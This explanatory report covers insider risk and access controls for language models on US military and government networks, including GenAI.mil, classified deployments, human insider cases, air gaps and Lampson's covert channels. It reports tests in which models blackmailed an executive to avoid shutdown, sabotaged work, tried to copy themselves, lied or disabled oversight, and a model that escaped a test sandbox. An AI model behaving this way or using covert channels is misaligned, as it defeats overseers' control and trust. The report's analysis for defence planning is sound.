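# Insider threat and access controls for military and government use of large language models

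## Where do governments run language models, and who can use them?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then write prose, produce computer code and answer questions. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Armed forces and government agencies now run such models on networks closed to the public, for vetted soldiers, civil servants and contractors. This keeps outsiders from using the models, but someone with legitimate access could still use one to do harm. How serious that danger is depends partly on which networks the models run on, what other information those networks hold and how many people can log in.

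The United States is the best documented case, and most of the record concerns its Department of Defense. The department has also called itself the Department of War since President Trump signed an executive order to that effect in 2025. Its legal name remains the Department of Defense, and changing it would take an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

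### Clearances, compartments and impact levels

A security clearance is a formal finding that the government may trust a person with information up to a stated level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. According to DW, unauthorised disclosure of Secret information could seriously damage national security. For Top Secret, the official phrase is "exceptionally grave damage".

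A security clearance sets the highest level of classified information a person may see, but it does not entitle them to everything up to that level. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people may see only what their work requires, so an analyst who studies shipping may not see the design file of a submarine reactor, whatever their clearance. For the most sensitive subjects, the government adds compartments, which are subsets of classified information open only to named, specially approved people. Special Access Programs, which often protect new weapons and unusual operations, work this way.

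The US government also holds a large body of controlled unclassified information (CUI). Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) defines CUI as sensitive information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. Personnel records and some technical drawings are typical examples. Handling CUI requires a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance.

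When the department moves information into a commercial cloud, it uses a scale of impact levels (IL) to decide how much protection the cloud must offer. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the rules, and its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) recognises levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. An earlier revision merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours. Officials now also refer to an IL7.

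| Impact level | Information | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified and not controlled | Over the cloud company's own internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Through a guarded access point on the department's network |
| IL5 | CUI that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | Through the same kind of guarded access point |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Through clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks |
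| IL7 | Top Secret and other highly sensitive information | Outside DISA's scale, under separate rules |

IL7, in the last row, is only a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DISA's guide excludes missions above Secret, so IL7, unlike IL5 and IL6, has no single public list of requirements.

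Network isolation means running a model on a network cut off from the internet. The strictest form is an air gap, where the system has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network and data gets in or out only when somebody physically carries it. IL6 allows more than one arrangement. A standalone cloud can be truly air-gapped, while a cloud connected to SIPRNet, the department's worldwide network for Secret material, has no open path to the internet but shares a network with many authorised people. The difference matters much more for insider threats than for attacks by hackers abroad.

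DISA also restricts who can administer and use these systems. From IL4 to IL6, administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", which includes permanent residents. Ordinary users may include foreign personnel where policy allows and the responsible official approves. Everyone logs in with a government smart card or equivalent digital certificate unless a department working group grants an exception. The department also holds the encryption keys for its stored data, partly, according to the guide, to limit the insider threat from the cloud company's staff. This is a sensible precaution against a technician at the data centre, but it doesn't protect against an authorised user who asks a model to read the same files, because the system decrypts them for that use.

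### GenAI.mil: unclassified work

The Department of War's main platform for language models is GenAI.mil, a website that opened on 9 December 2025. The department named Google's Gemini for Government as the first model and promised others for all civilians, contractors and military personnel (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Two more arrived on 31 August 2026, when the department announced, in separate releases, ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI. All three are accredited for controlled unclassified information at IL5.

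Staff use the models mostly for office work. ChatGPT Mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the department suggests Grok for tasks such as market research by procurement staff. An official quoted by Military Times recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for tasks that involve a lot of text. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data.

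Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, told its staff that using GenAI.mil requires a common access card, which is the department's standard identity card with a chip, and a connection to the department's nonclassified network. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then a senior official in the department's AI office, described the intended users as anyone with such a card, including contractors. The card establishes who someone is and that they work for the department, but it is not a security clearance, and many cardholders have no access to classified material. "Vetted" users may therefore have undergone very different levels of scrutiny, and on GenAI.mil that scrutiny can be fairly limited.

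Use of generative AI in the Department of War grew quickly. About 80,000 people there used it when the second Trump administration took office, many of them through models from military laboratories that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, called "homebrew." GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The figure was 1.3 million by May, and by the end of August the department counted more than 1.7 million users out of a workforce of over 3 million.

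The September figures are harder to reconcile. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 22 September Mazol repeated the 1.7 million total and estimated that half a million people use the platform nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher number from another top official. The total who have ever logged in cannot be smaller than the number who logged in during a single week, so either Mazol was repeating the August count or the two officials were counting different things. The estimate of daily users is probably more useful for judging insider risk, because someone who tried the site once in January adds little to that risk.

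GenAI.mil is restricted but not strictly isolated from the internet. The launch release advertised that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. It also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Other connections were still missing in September 2026. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official complained that other software could not call the models and that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. However, the department had by then reported hundreds of thousands of agents (models that take actions through software tools) on the platform.

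The same official pays for a commercial chatbot and said that 20 minutes with it at home matches four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but it suggests an ordinary insider problem. If the approved tool is much worse than the public one, some staff will be tempted to use the public one for their work.

### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The AI will be deployed on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7) for "lawful operational use".

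The eight agreements do not give every classified user eight chatbots, because several of the firms mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the group as a mixture of model developers, open-source providers and infrastructure companies. In a letter to the defence secretary that July, Warren (2026), a US senator, pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released a model. Breaking Defense reported that some companies were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement, and the department gave no dates for when the models would become available. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorised to operate on classified networks.

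The strongest evidence of actual use comes from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software for combining operational data for commanders and analysts. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial model to enter classified work, through Palantir, but the department later dropped Anthropic after a dispute over permitted uses. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched months earlier. By then Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT, along with Grok, which he said they found much faster. Harper reported the same month that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, but that figure covers the whole system, and some of those users may never query a language model.

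GenAI.mil is also supposed to expand to classified networks. In May, Mapes said that the department wanted to extend it to IL6 and IL7. In September, Mazol described the expansion as still to come and said it would cover SIPRNet, the Top Secret network JWICS, and Special Access Programs. Including Special Access Programs would bring general-purpose language models into the most tightly compartmented information that the department holds. On the unclassified side, a model serves anyone with the right card, and all of these users may in principle handle the same broad category of material. Inside a compartment, the list of permitted readers can be very short, and a model that serves several compartments has to keep each one's information from users who aren't on its list.

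### Other governments and civilian agencies

Less detail is public about other government deployments. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing, opened USAi, a shared platform for federal staff to try models from several companies. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection, an early example of an air-gapped deployment of a large commercial model.

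NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for its operational command, and in November it contracted with Google for an air-gapped cloud at its joint training and analysis centre in Poland. The British Ministry of Defence made a similar agreement with Google in September 2025. These announcements show that the infrastructure exists or is coming, but they give much less information about which models run on it and who can use them.

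The evidence about China is mostly indirect. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. A research paper about a tool is weak evidence of how widely soldiers use it, and outsiders know little about the access rules. The American numbers are not a reliable guide to use in other countries.

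### Insiders and catastrophic misuse

The usual American definition of an insider comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps agencies that hold classified information to set up programmes against insider threats. The president created it by executive order in October 2011, under the joint leadership of the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Its *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources", which include people, buildings, information, equipment and networks. The insider threat is the risk that such a person "will use their authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to the organisation.

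Because the definition includes the word "unwittingly", it covers not only a spy but also a logistics officer who pastes a Secret paragraph into a chatbot on an unclassified network. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise counts malicious, complacent and unintentional acts. The Task Force wrote its definition for people, but the term also fits an AI agent with its own account and permissions, because such an agent has the same kind of access as an employee.

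One of the Task Force's cases shows why authorised access is treated separately from hacking. American Superconductor, an energy company in Massachusetts, kept its most valuable software on a separate server in Europe and sharply limited access to it. A Chinese customer won over an employee in Austria who had that access, and he stole the source code and received $20,000. The company's barriers against outsiders may have worked perfectly well. It had employed more than 900 people, and by July 2015 about 250 remained.

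Catastrophic misuse is a much narrower idea. It means deliberately using a model to try to cause mass casualties, carry out crippling sabotage or seize power unlawfully, which excludes carelessness and most espionage. Someone who seeks a model's help to make a pathogen more transmissible or to disable a country's power grid is attempting catastrophic misuse, even if no classified file is leaked. The Task Force's definition covers this danger imperfectly because it concerns harm to the insider's own organisation, and an official who turns a government's models against the public might have the approval of the people in charge.

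Where a model runs affects both dangers. A model on an IL6 or IL7 network is separated from the public internet, so outsiders cannot query it and it cannot simply post information to a public website. But the department installs models there to "streamline data synthesis", in the words of its May release, which means letting them read and combine classified material on a user's behalf. GenAI.mil gives an insider less sensitive material, but it also has a link to web search and far more users to hide among.

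## Who are the insiders, and what could each do with a model?

A forgetful clerk and a foreign spy both count as insiders. What each could do with a language model depends partly on whether they mean harm, what they can already access, whom they can give orders to, and what they want to achieve.

An insider's intent, access and authority over others are concepts from personnel security, the discipline of managing the risk from trusted staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes how known insiders differ in intent and access, and gives authority over others as one reason insiders can do more damage than outsiders. An insider's goal also matters, because a model that helps a thief find documents may be useless to someone who wants to disable a power station.

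| Insider | Intent to harm | Access | Authority over others | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | None | An ordinary account | Usually little | Getting work done faster |
| Leaker or spy | Deliberate | Classified files within a clearance | Usually little | Giving secrets to the press or a foreign state |
| Saboteur | Deliberate | Systems they can alter or delete | Usually little | Revenge or disruption |
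| Would-be mass attacker | Deliberate | A laboratory, weapon or control system | Varies | Mass casualties |
| Administrator or contractor | Varies | The model's settings, files and logs | Little on paper | Any of the above |
| Senior official | Varies | Very broad | High | Convenience, or in the worst case unlawful power |
| The model itself | Disputed | Whatever permissions its account has | None on paper | Whatever its training and instructions produce |

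One person can fit several rows, and people move between them. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, and that insiders typically pick up more access than their role gave them. A clean background check at hiring is therefore weak evidence that the same person is trustworthy ten years later.

A model could help insiders in roughly four ways. It can search faster than they can, supply expertise they don't have, write working code, or do tasks that would otherwise require accomplices. How much this helps depends on what the insider lacks.

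### Careless users

Careless users are mostly short of time, and a model mainly increases how far their mistakes can spread. A clerk working by hand might misfile one document, but an agent given broad permissions and a vague instruction by that clerk can repeat the mistake across a whole system before anyone checks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public information, cites an outage at Amazon Web Services after a coding agent pushed unreviewed changes.

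A careless user can also make catastrophic misuse easier for someone else, for instance by leaving an agent running with access to files that a colleague shouldn't see.

### Leakers and spies

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, passed hundreds of thousands of classified reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks in 2010. A court martial convicted her in 2013 of violating the Espionage Act and of other offences, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013. Federal prosecutors charged him that year, but he has lived in Russia since then and has not stood trial. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists both among insiders who had authorised access to the material at issue.

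Both leakers took far more files than one person could read closely. Copying in bulk saves a leaker from deciding which files matter, but it moves a lot of data, which security staff can look for. A model that can search and summarise classified files could find the important ones first. The leaker might then need to take only a few pages, though their questions to the model could also leave a record.

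Nathan Laatsch's case suggests why a few pages might be enough. Laatsch was an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. He worked with the Insider Threat Division and held a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer secrets, citing his disagreement with the Trump administration. The FBI identified him from images of his identity cards, on which he had blacked out only his name and photograph, and an undercover agent began writing to him.

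According to court records quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, cameras at the agency filmed him writing notes at his desk, tearing them from the pad, folding them and stuffing them into his socks. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia. It held nine typed documents with information marked up to Secret or Top Secret. He told the FBI that he would not refuse money but was more interested in citizenship of the foreign country.

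Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports that he admitted copying the intelligence and giving it to the undercover agent. A judge will sentence him in January 2027, and he could receive life imprisonment.

These accounts don't mention a language model. But Laatsch had told the agent that he could reach several repositories of classified information, and he was copying by hand, so he was probably limited more by how much text he could take out than by how much he could read. A model that could condense fifty reports into one page would help someone in that position a good deal. It wouldn't have to reveal anything above the user's clearance, and each request could look like ordinary analysis.

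### Saboteurs

The best evidence so far of an insider using an AI tool during an attack on government systems comes from the prosecution of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. The brothers worked for a company in Washington that provided software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The company fired both on 18 February 2025.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb was still connected. The indictment alleges that he issued commands to delete a first government database at 4:56, deleted one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security at 4:58, and a minute later asked an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases. It also alleges that he asked an AI tool about clearing logs again at 5:44 and had deleted about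 96 databases, including investigative files, by 5:52.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* records that Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and lists his sentencing for 16 December. A federal jury convicted Sohaib of charges relating to the deletion of the databases, and the department put his maximum sentence at 21 years. The department's summary of Muneeb's plea lists the counts but does not mention an AI tool. The questions to the tool are therefore best treated as allegations, though much of the surrounding conduct is no longer in dispute.

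The indictment also alleges more broadly that the brothers used an AI tool whenever they did not know the database commands they needed. The two questions it quotes support a narrower claim, since both are about covering up and the first came after the deletions had begun. Muneeb had also pleaded guilty in 2015 to accessing a protected computer without authorisation, so he was not a beginner. If the allegations are right, the tool probably saved him a few minutes of looking things up when he was short of time.

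By then the brothers were former insiders, and Muneeb still had access only because the company had failed to remove it. The indictment does not identify the AI tool. A saboteur can get general advice about common software from a public chatbot on a phone, whatever the government does with its own models. An isolated model would help a saboteur more if it had information about how the agency's own systems fit together, or if it could run the commands itself.

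### Would-be mass attackers

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

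The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone, but no jury ever tested that conclusion. A year later, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Investigators also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory, but his guilt remains less certain than that of Manning or Laatsch.

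If the Justice Department was right, Ivins already had the organism, the equipment, the skills and a legitimate reason to be in the room. A language model could have offered him little, except perhaps help with the parts of the plan outside microbiology. A greater worry is a colleague, such as a technician or a guard, who can reach dangerous material but does not know how to use it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this possibility after comparing an example safety case, built around a company called RobotCorp, with British official guidance on human insiders. One surprise was that the safety case had not considered an AI system improving the skills of malign employees.

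It is uncertain how far a model could close that gap, because much laboratory skill comes from practice, which a written answer does not provide. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, also by Martin and Mercer, notes that most AI systems have little ability to act on physical objects, but predicts that this limit will weaken as robots improve. For now, the mass attacker still has to do the physical work, which requires materials and a place to use them. Government laboratories are among the few places where a person can have both legally, so a model there could matter more than the same model in an office.

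### Administrators and contractors

The people who run the system could attack the model as well as use it. An administrator may be able to change its instructions, switch off a filter, read other users' conversations or copy the files that make up the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) is about AI companies, but its description of insiders also fits a government network well. Staff or contractors with privileged access might catastrophically misuse a model, steal it or maliciously alter it, for reasons ranging from a personal grievance to work for a foreign state. The paper adds that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

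Terry Childs, the chief network engineer for San Francisco's city government, is an earlier example of this kind of insider. In 2008 he refused to hand over administrative control of parts of the network he had built. He had little formal authority, but for a time his superiors could not control the city's own equipment. A jury convicted him in 2010, and a California appeals court upheld the verdict.

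If a model drafts summaries for several hundred analysts, an administrator could shape what all of them read by adding one hidden instruction. Without the model, he would have to recruit or deceive them one at a time. This is probably the clearest case of an insider using a model in place of accomplices. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not stop him, because he doesn't have to ask it for anything dangerous.

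The DISA rules on citizenship for administrators narrow the field, but Childs, Snowden and Laatsch show how little nationality reveals about a grievance.

### Senior officials

Senior officials have wide access, but they aren't always careful with it. John Bolton, who was US National Security Advisor in 2018 and 2019, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to wilfully retaining national defence information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, he kept diary-like notes that included foreign military plans and covert US actions, and sent them to two relatives through personal accounts. A hacker believed to have links to Iran later broke into one of those accounts. The case illustrates the range of material that one senior official handles, though it involved no AI and no attempt at catastrophic misuse.

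The graver danger is an official who uses a model for an unlawful purpose. Such a person has usually needed many subordinates to plan, draft, write code and watch others, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. If a model did part of this work, fewer people would have to agree. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for the loss of civilian control, includes a test of its safeguards against a formally senior person acting outside their legal powers. It recommends that several bodies share the controls for recovering a compromised system.

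### The model as an insider

In a June 2026 memo, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network argue that the US government should treat the models themselves as a source of insider risk. They reduce the official definitions to two elements: authorised access to critical resources, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm.

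Models on classified networks and the agents on GenAI.mil easily meet the first element. The memo adds that a model may gain what CISA's guidance calls a "special understanding" of an organisation, because it reads so much about the organisation's systems and their weaknesses.

The evidence for the second element comes mostly from tests of misalignment, in which a model's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or operators intended. The memo lists tests in which models reported information to outsiders, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In others, models covertly sought access to restricted tools, lied about their actions or tried to disable oversight. The memo matches these behaviours to official categories of insider harm such as leaks, theft and sabotage.

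*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes the best-known of these tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency towards blackmail, but by May 2026 it was reporting a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

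Later experiments tested subtler behaviour. Anthropic placed models in a fictional research project at an AI company to see whether they would secretly change the work instead of refusing it or raising a concern. Several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. An employer would want to know about disclosed interventions as well as secret ones, but only the secret ones resemble spying.

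The memo gives the main reason to be cautious about such results, which is that misbehaviour in controlled, adversarial tests "does not necessarily entail that AI models will behave in this manner once deployed". Martin and Mercer are wary of reading intent into a test at all. They discuss a model that traded shares on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager. The prompts had said that management disapproved of insider trading, from which most people would infer that they shouldn't do it. Martin and Mercer think the model may have pursued its stated goal of making money without drawing that inference.

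Some of the memo's matches with official categories are also loose. It classes blackmail as a possible leak, but the definition it uses is a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media. A threat sent to an executive would not meet that definition unless the model carried it out, and perhaps not even then.

Evidence from everyday use is starting to appear, though it is hard to interpret. *Signals in the Noise* reports findings by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. The centre found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden goals while avoiding oversight. This is equal to about 0.4 per cent of the transcripts, and there were nearly five times as many incidents in the last month as in the first. That percentage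 is a poor guide to how often models behave this way, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones, and the increase could partly reflect wider use of agents. The incidents show that behaviour of this general kind happens outside laboratories, but not that models are operating on their own outside human control.

A model could also cause harm without appearing to scheme. *Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical ministry of defence that gives an AI system control over supplies, transport and purchasing. The system pursues its efficiency targets and gives plausible explanations when staff question it. Over six months it leaves forward positions short of supplies, and nobody notices until the fighting starts. Every action uses access that the ministry granted, so there is no break-in to detect.

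Such a system fits the memo's definition, but a programme that looks for disgruntled employees would probably miss it, which the memo calls a coverage gap. Most official frameworks define an insider as a person or personnel, so programmes built on them may not naturally extend to software.

The main objection is that these programmes depend on facts about people. Investigators look for the traditional motives, which Graves lists as money, ideology, coercion and ego, and she accepts that models have none of them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* makes the related point that if an AI agent has no motivation, the routes to harm that depend on scheming may never arise. The law is also written for people. People with clearances accept a legal duty to keep secrets and know the penalties for breaking it, but a model has no liberty or pension to lose. Laatsch could spend his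 life in prison, while Bolton agreed to a $2.25 million fine and will lose his federal pension.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that talk of AI seizing control can make an accident sound deliberate and draw attention away from the humans responsible. In the supply example, people chose the efficiency targets and approved the permissions. Anyone reporting on the failure ought to name those choices before speculating about the model's goals.

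This objection defeats part of the memo's case. The memo goes too far in calling the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Background checks on debts and foreign relatives have no obvious equivalent for a model, and neither does the threat of prison. An agency can also inspect a model in ways it cannot inspect a person. As Graves points out, it can pause the model, copy it, test it at scale and partly examine its internal activity.

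The narrower claim still holds, because neither the official definition nor the memo's proposals require a human motive. The memo proposes testing models in the settings where agencies will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. Other offices already do some of this work. Graves mentions the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the Pentagon's own testing programme, but argues that no existing effort fully addresses whether a trusted system is still using its access as the agency intended.

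Treating the model as a separate insider may also hide the more likely danger of a person and a model acting together. The comparison with British guidance found that the RobotCorp safety case had overlooked AI influence over staff and AI that helps an outside attacker reach company data. It concluded that harm could come from people and AI collaborating, wittingly or unwittingly. An agent that follows a spy's instructions exactly is obeying its user, so a test for misaligned goals might not flag it.

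## What does isolating a model prevent?

Isolation limits an agent's connections, and therefore the damage it can do if it obeys a spy. Containment combines network isolation, which cuts a model's network off from the internet, with functional isolation, which keeps the model from operating other systems, such as weapons, laboratory equipment or administrator tools.

A model can have functional isolation without network isolation, or the reverse. A public chatbot that only produces text has functional isolation, though anyone can use it. An agent on a Secret network that can place orders in a military supply system has network isolation, but it could still order all the stock out of a warehouse.

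A government model could lead to harm in four ways. An outsider could reach the model and use it or tamper with it. Data could leave the network, and so could the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which amount to the model itself. The model could act on another system. Or an authorised user could carry an answer out of the building, on paper or in their head.

| Path to harm | Network isolation | Functional isolation |
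|---|---|---|
| An outsider reaches the model | Closes the route from the internet, but not an infected device that someone carries in | Does little |
| Data or weights leave | Closes the direct route to the internet, but not a drive in a pocket | Keeps the model from sending files, but not a user from copying them |
| The model acts on other systems | Protects only systems outside the network | Closes it while the model has no tools |
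| A user carries the answer away | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

Network isolation limits which computers can exchange data, and functional isolation limits what the model can operate. Both restrict machines, so they leave open the last path, which runs through the people the model was installed to answer.

### Outsiders and the air gap

Network isolation works well against strangers on the internet, who cannot reach the model. Attackers have crossed air gaps, however. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 whose likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that its final goal was to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and to hide the changes from the plant's operators.

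The Stuxnet worm kept a log of its own spread. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that O Murchu used this log to show that every infection had started outside the plant, although early accounts suggested that the worm had escaped from it. Researchers also named the five initial victims. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, the attackers infected contractors whose security was weaker than the plant's, and the contractors eventually carried their infected USB sticks and mobile devices on site. The contractors had legitimate access, so they count as insiders, though presumably unwitting ones.

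*How Stuxnet Spreads*, a study of the worm's possible routes through an industrial site, calls it unrealistic to assume an air gap between control systems and office networks, because a plant has to exchange information to operate. It also warns against guarding only the obvious routes, such as USB drives. An isolated language model similarly needs security patches, new versions and up-to-date documents. Somebody has to bring each of these across the gap, and any of them could carry malicious content.

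Stuxnet is weaker evidence against air gaps than its fame suggests. Its creators needed several software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, along with the first known tool for hiding malicious code on an industrial controller. Few organisations could do this, so the air gap probably kept out nearly everyone else. The worm also carried its own instructions and did not need to send data back. An outsider who wants to use a language model has to send questions in and get answers out, which is harder across an air gap. But someone who only wants to corrupt the model, or the documents it reads, needs to cross the gap only once.

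### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller the "confinement problem". An agency that runs a company's model on secret files is in roughly the same position as this customer.

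Lampson thought programmers already knew how to stop a program from opening files without permission. Confinement, which means preventing a program from leaking the private data it is given, is harder because the program needs that data to do its job. Leaks are also harder to detect than malfunctions, because a malfunctioning program produces wrong answers while a leak usually leaves no sign.

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are simple. A program with a memory can store the data until its owner next uses the program. It can also write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or send the owner a message. Other leaks are less obvious. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode a little information in the amount charged. It can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary how hard the computer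 works, and a second program can read the changes in speed as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended for sending information.

A program that keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program cannot leak information. Lampson called this rule of total isolation "quite impractical", because even reading a file or sharing the processor involves the operating system. He proposed trusting the operating system instead and confining every untrusted program that the confined one calls. For bills and covert channels, the customer would decide in advance what the program could transmit, and the operating system would enforce the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or creating meaningless disk activity. This could be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit only how fast information can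 escape.

Even then, the operating system's designers have to find the channels before they can block them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

Government language models are designed to do things that Lampson's simplest rules for confining a program forbid. A service that saves conversations keeps information between uses, and one that looks up documents has to call other programs. A cloud company that charges by use also needs usage figures for the bill, and those figures could carry information out. This doesn't show that any model is leaking secrets through billing data, and a human spy has much easier methods. Confinement matters most when the agency distrusts the model itself or the company that supplied it.

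AI developers now face a version of this problem with their own models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access from a test environment that should have had none.

Limiting the speed of a leak protects large files much better than short ones. A covert channel carrying 100 bits a second would leak a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, in four minutes, but would take about 2,500 years to leak one terabyte of model weights. Stealing the weights therefore requires a fast connection or a physical drive, and network isolation and searches at the door help prevent this. But a short answer containing dangerous advice could get out by almost any route.

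### Agents and other systems

A model can damage whatever is inside its network even if nothing crosses the network's boundary. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes reports that Kiro, the Amazon coding agent discussed earlier, tried to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. It didn't need anyone's approval, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Cutting the agent off from the internet would not necessarily have helped, but requiring a person's approval before any deletion probably would have.

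GenAI.mil, the Department of War's unclassified platform, has had a tool for building agents since March 2026. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced it as Agent Designer, which lets people create an agent by describing what they want in ordinary language. According to *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department offered the tool to all 3 million personnel, and its agents could carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and be "shared with teams for immediate deployment".

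Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, had expected users to build a handful of agents, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. Users built more than 40,000 in the first week and have now deployed over half a million.

Breaking Defense reported that by mid-April users had built 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, an average of about eleven runs each. Some popular agents presumably account for thousands of those runs, so many others must have had very little use. The favourites included agents that draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would require, and a person is supposed to review the draft. These drafting agents are closer to saved sets of instructions than to software that runs a base, and most of the agents are probably less powerful than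 the totals suggest.

Sharing agents still gives insiders a new way to cause harm. Agent Designer may give ordinary users a limited form of an administrator's power to shape what others read, because colleagues who use a shared agent might never check its author's instructions for choosing or summarising documents.

Officials say the safeguards are adequate. One told Breaking Defense that the agents' approval at IL5 shows they meet "rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. But impact levels are mainly about protecting data in a cloud, so IL5 approval is good evidence about how the platform stores and transmits sensitive files, and much weaker evidence that each agent has only the powers it needs. The official also mentioned clear operational boundaries for agents but did not describe them. Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, praised the team that tests AI workflows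 for safety and reliability, and also said he was on "team 'Go Fast'".

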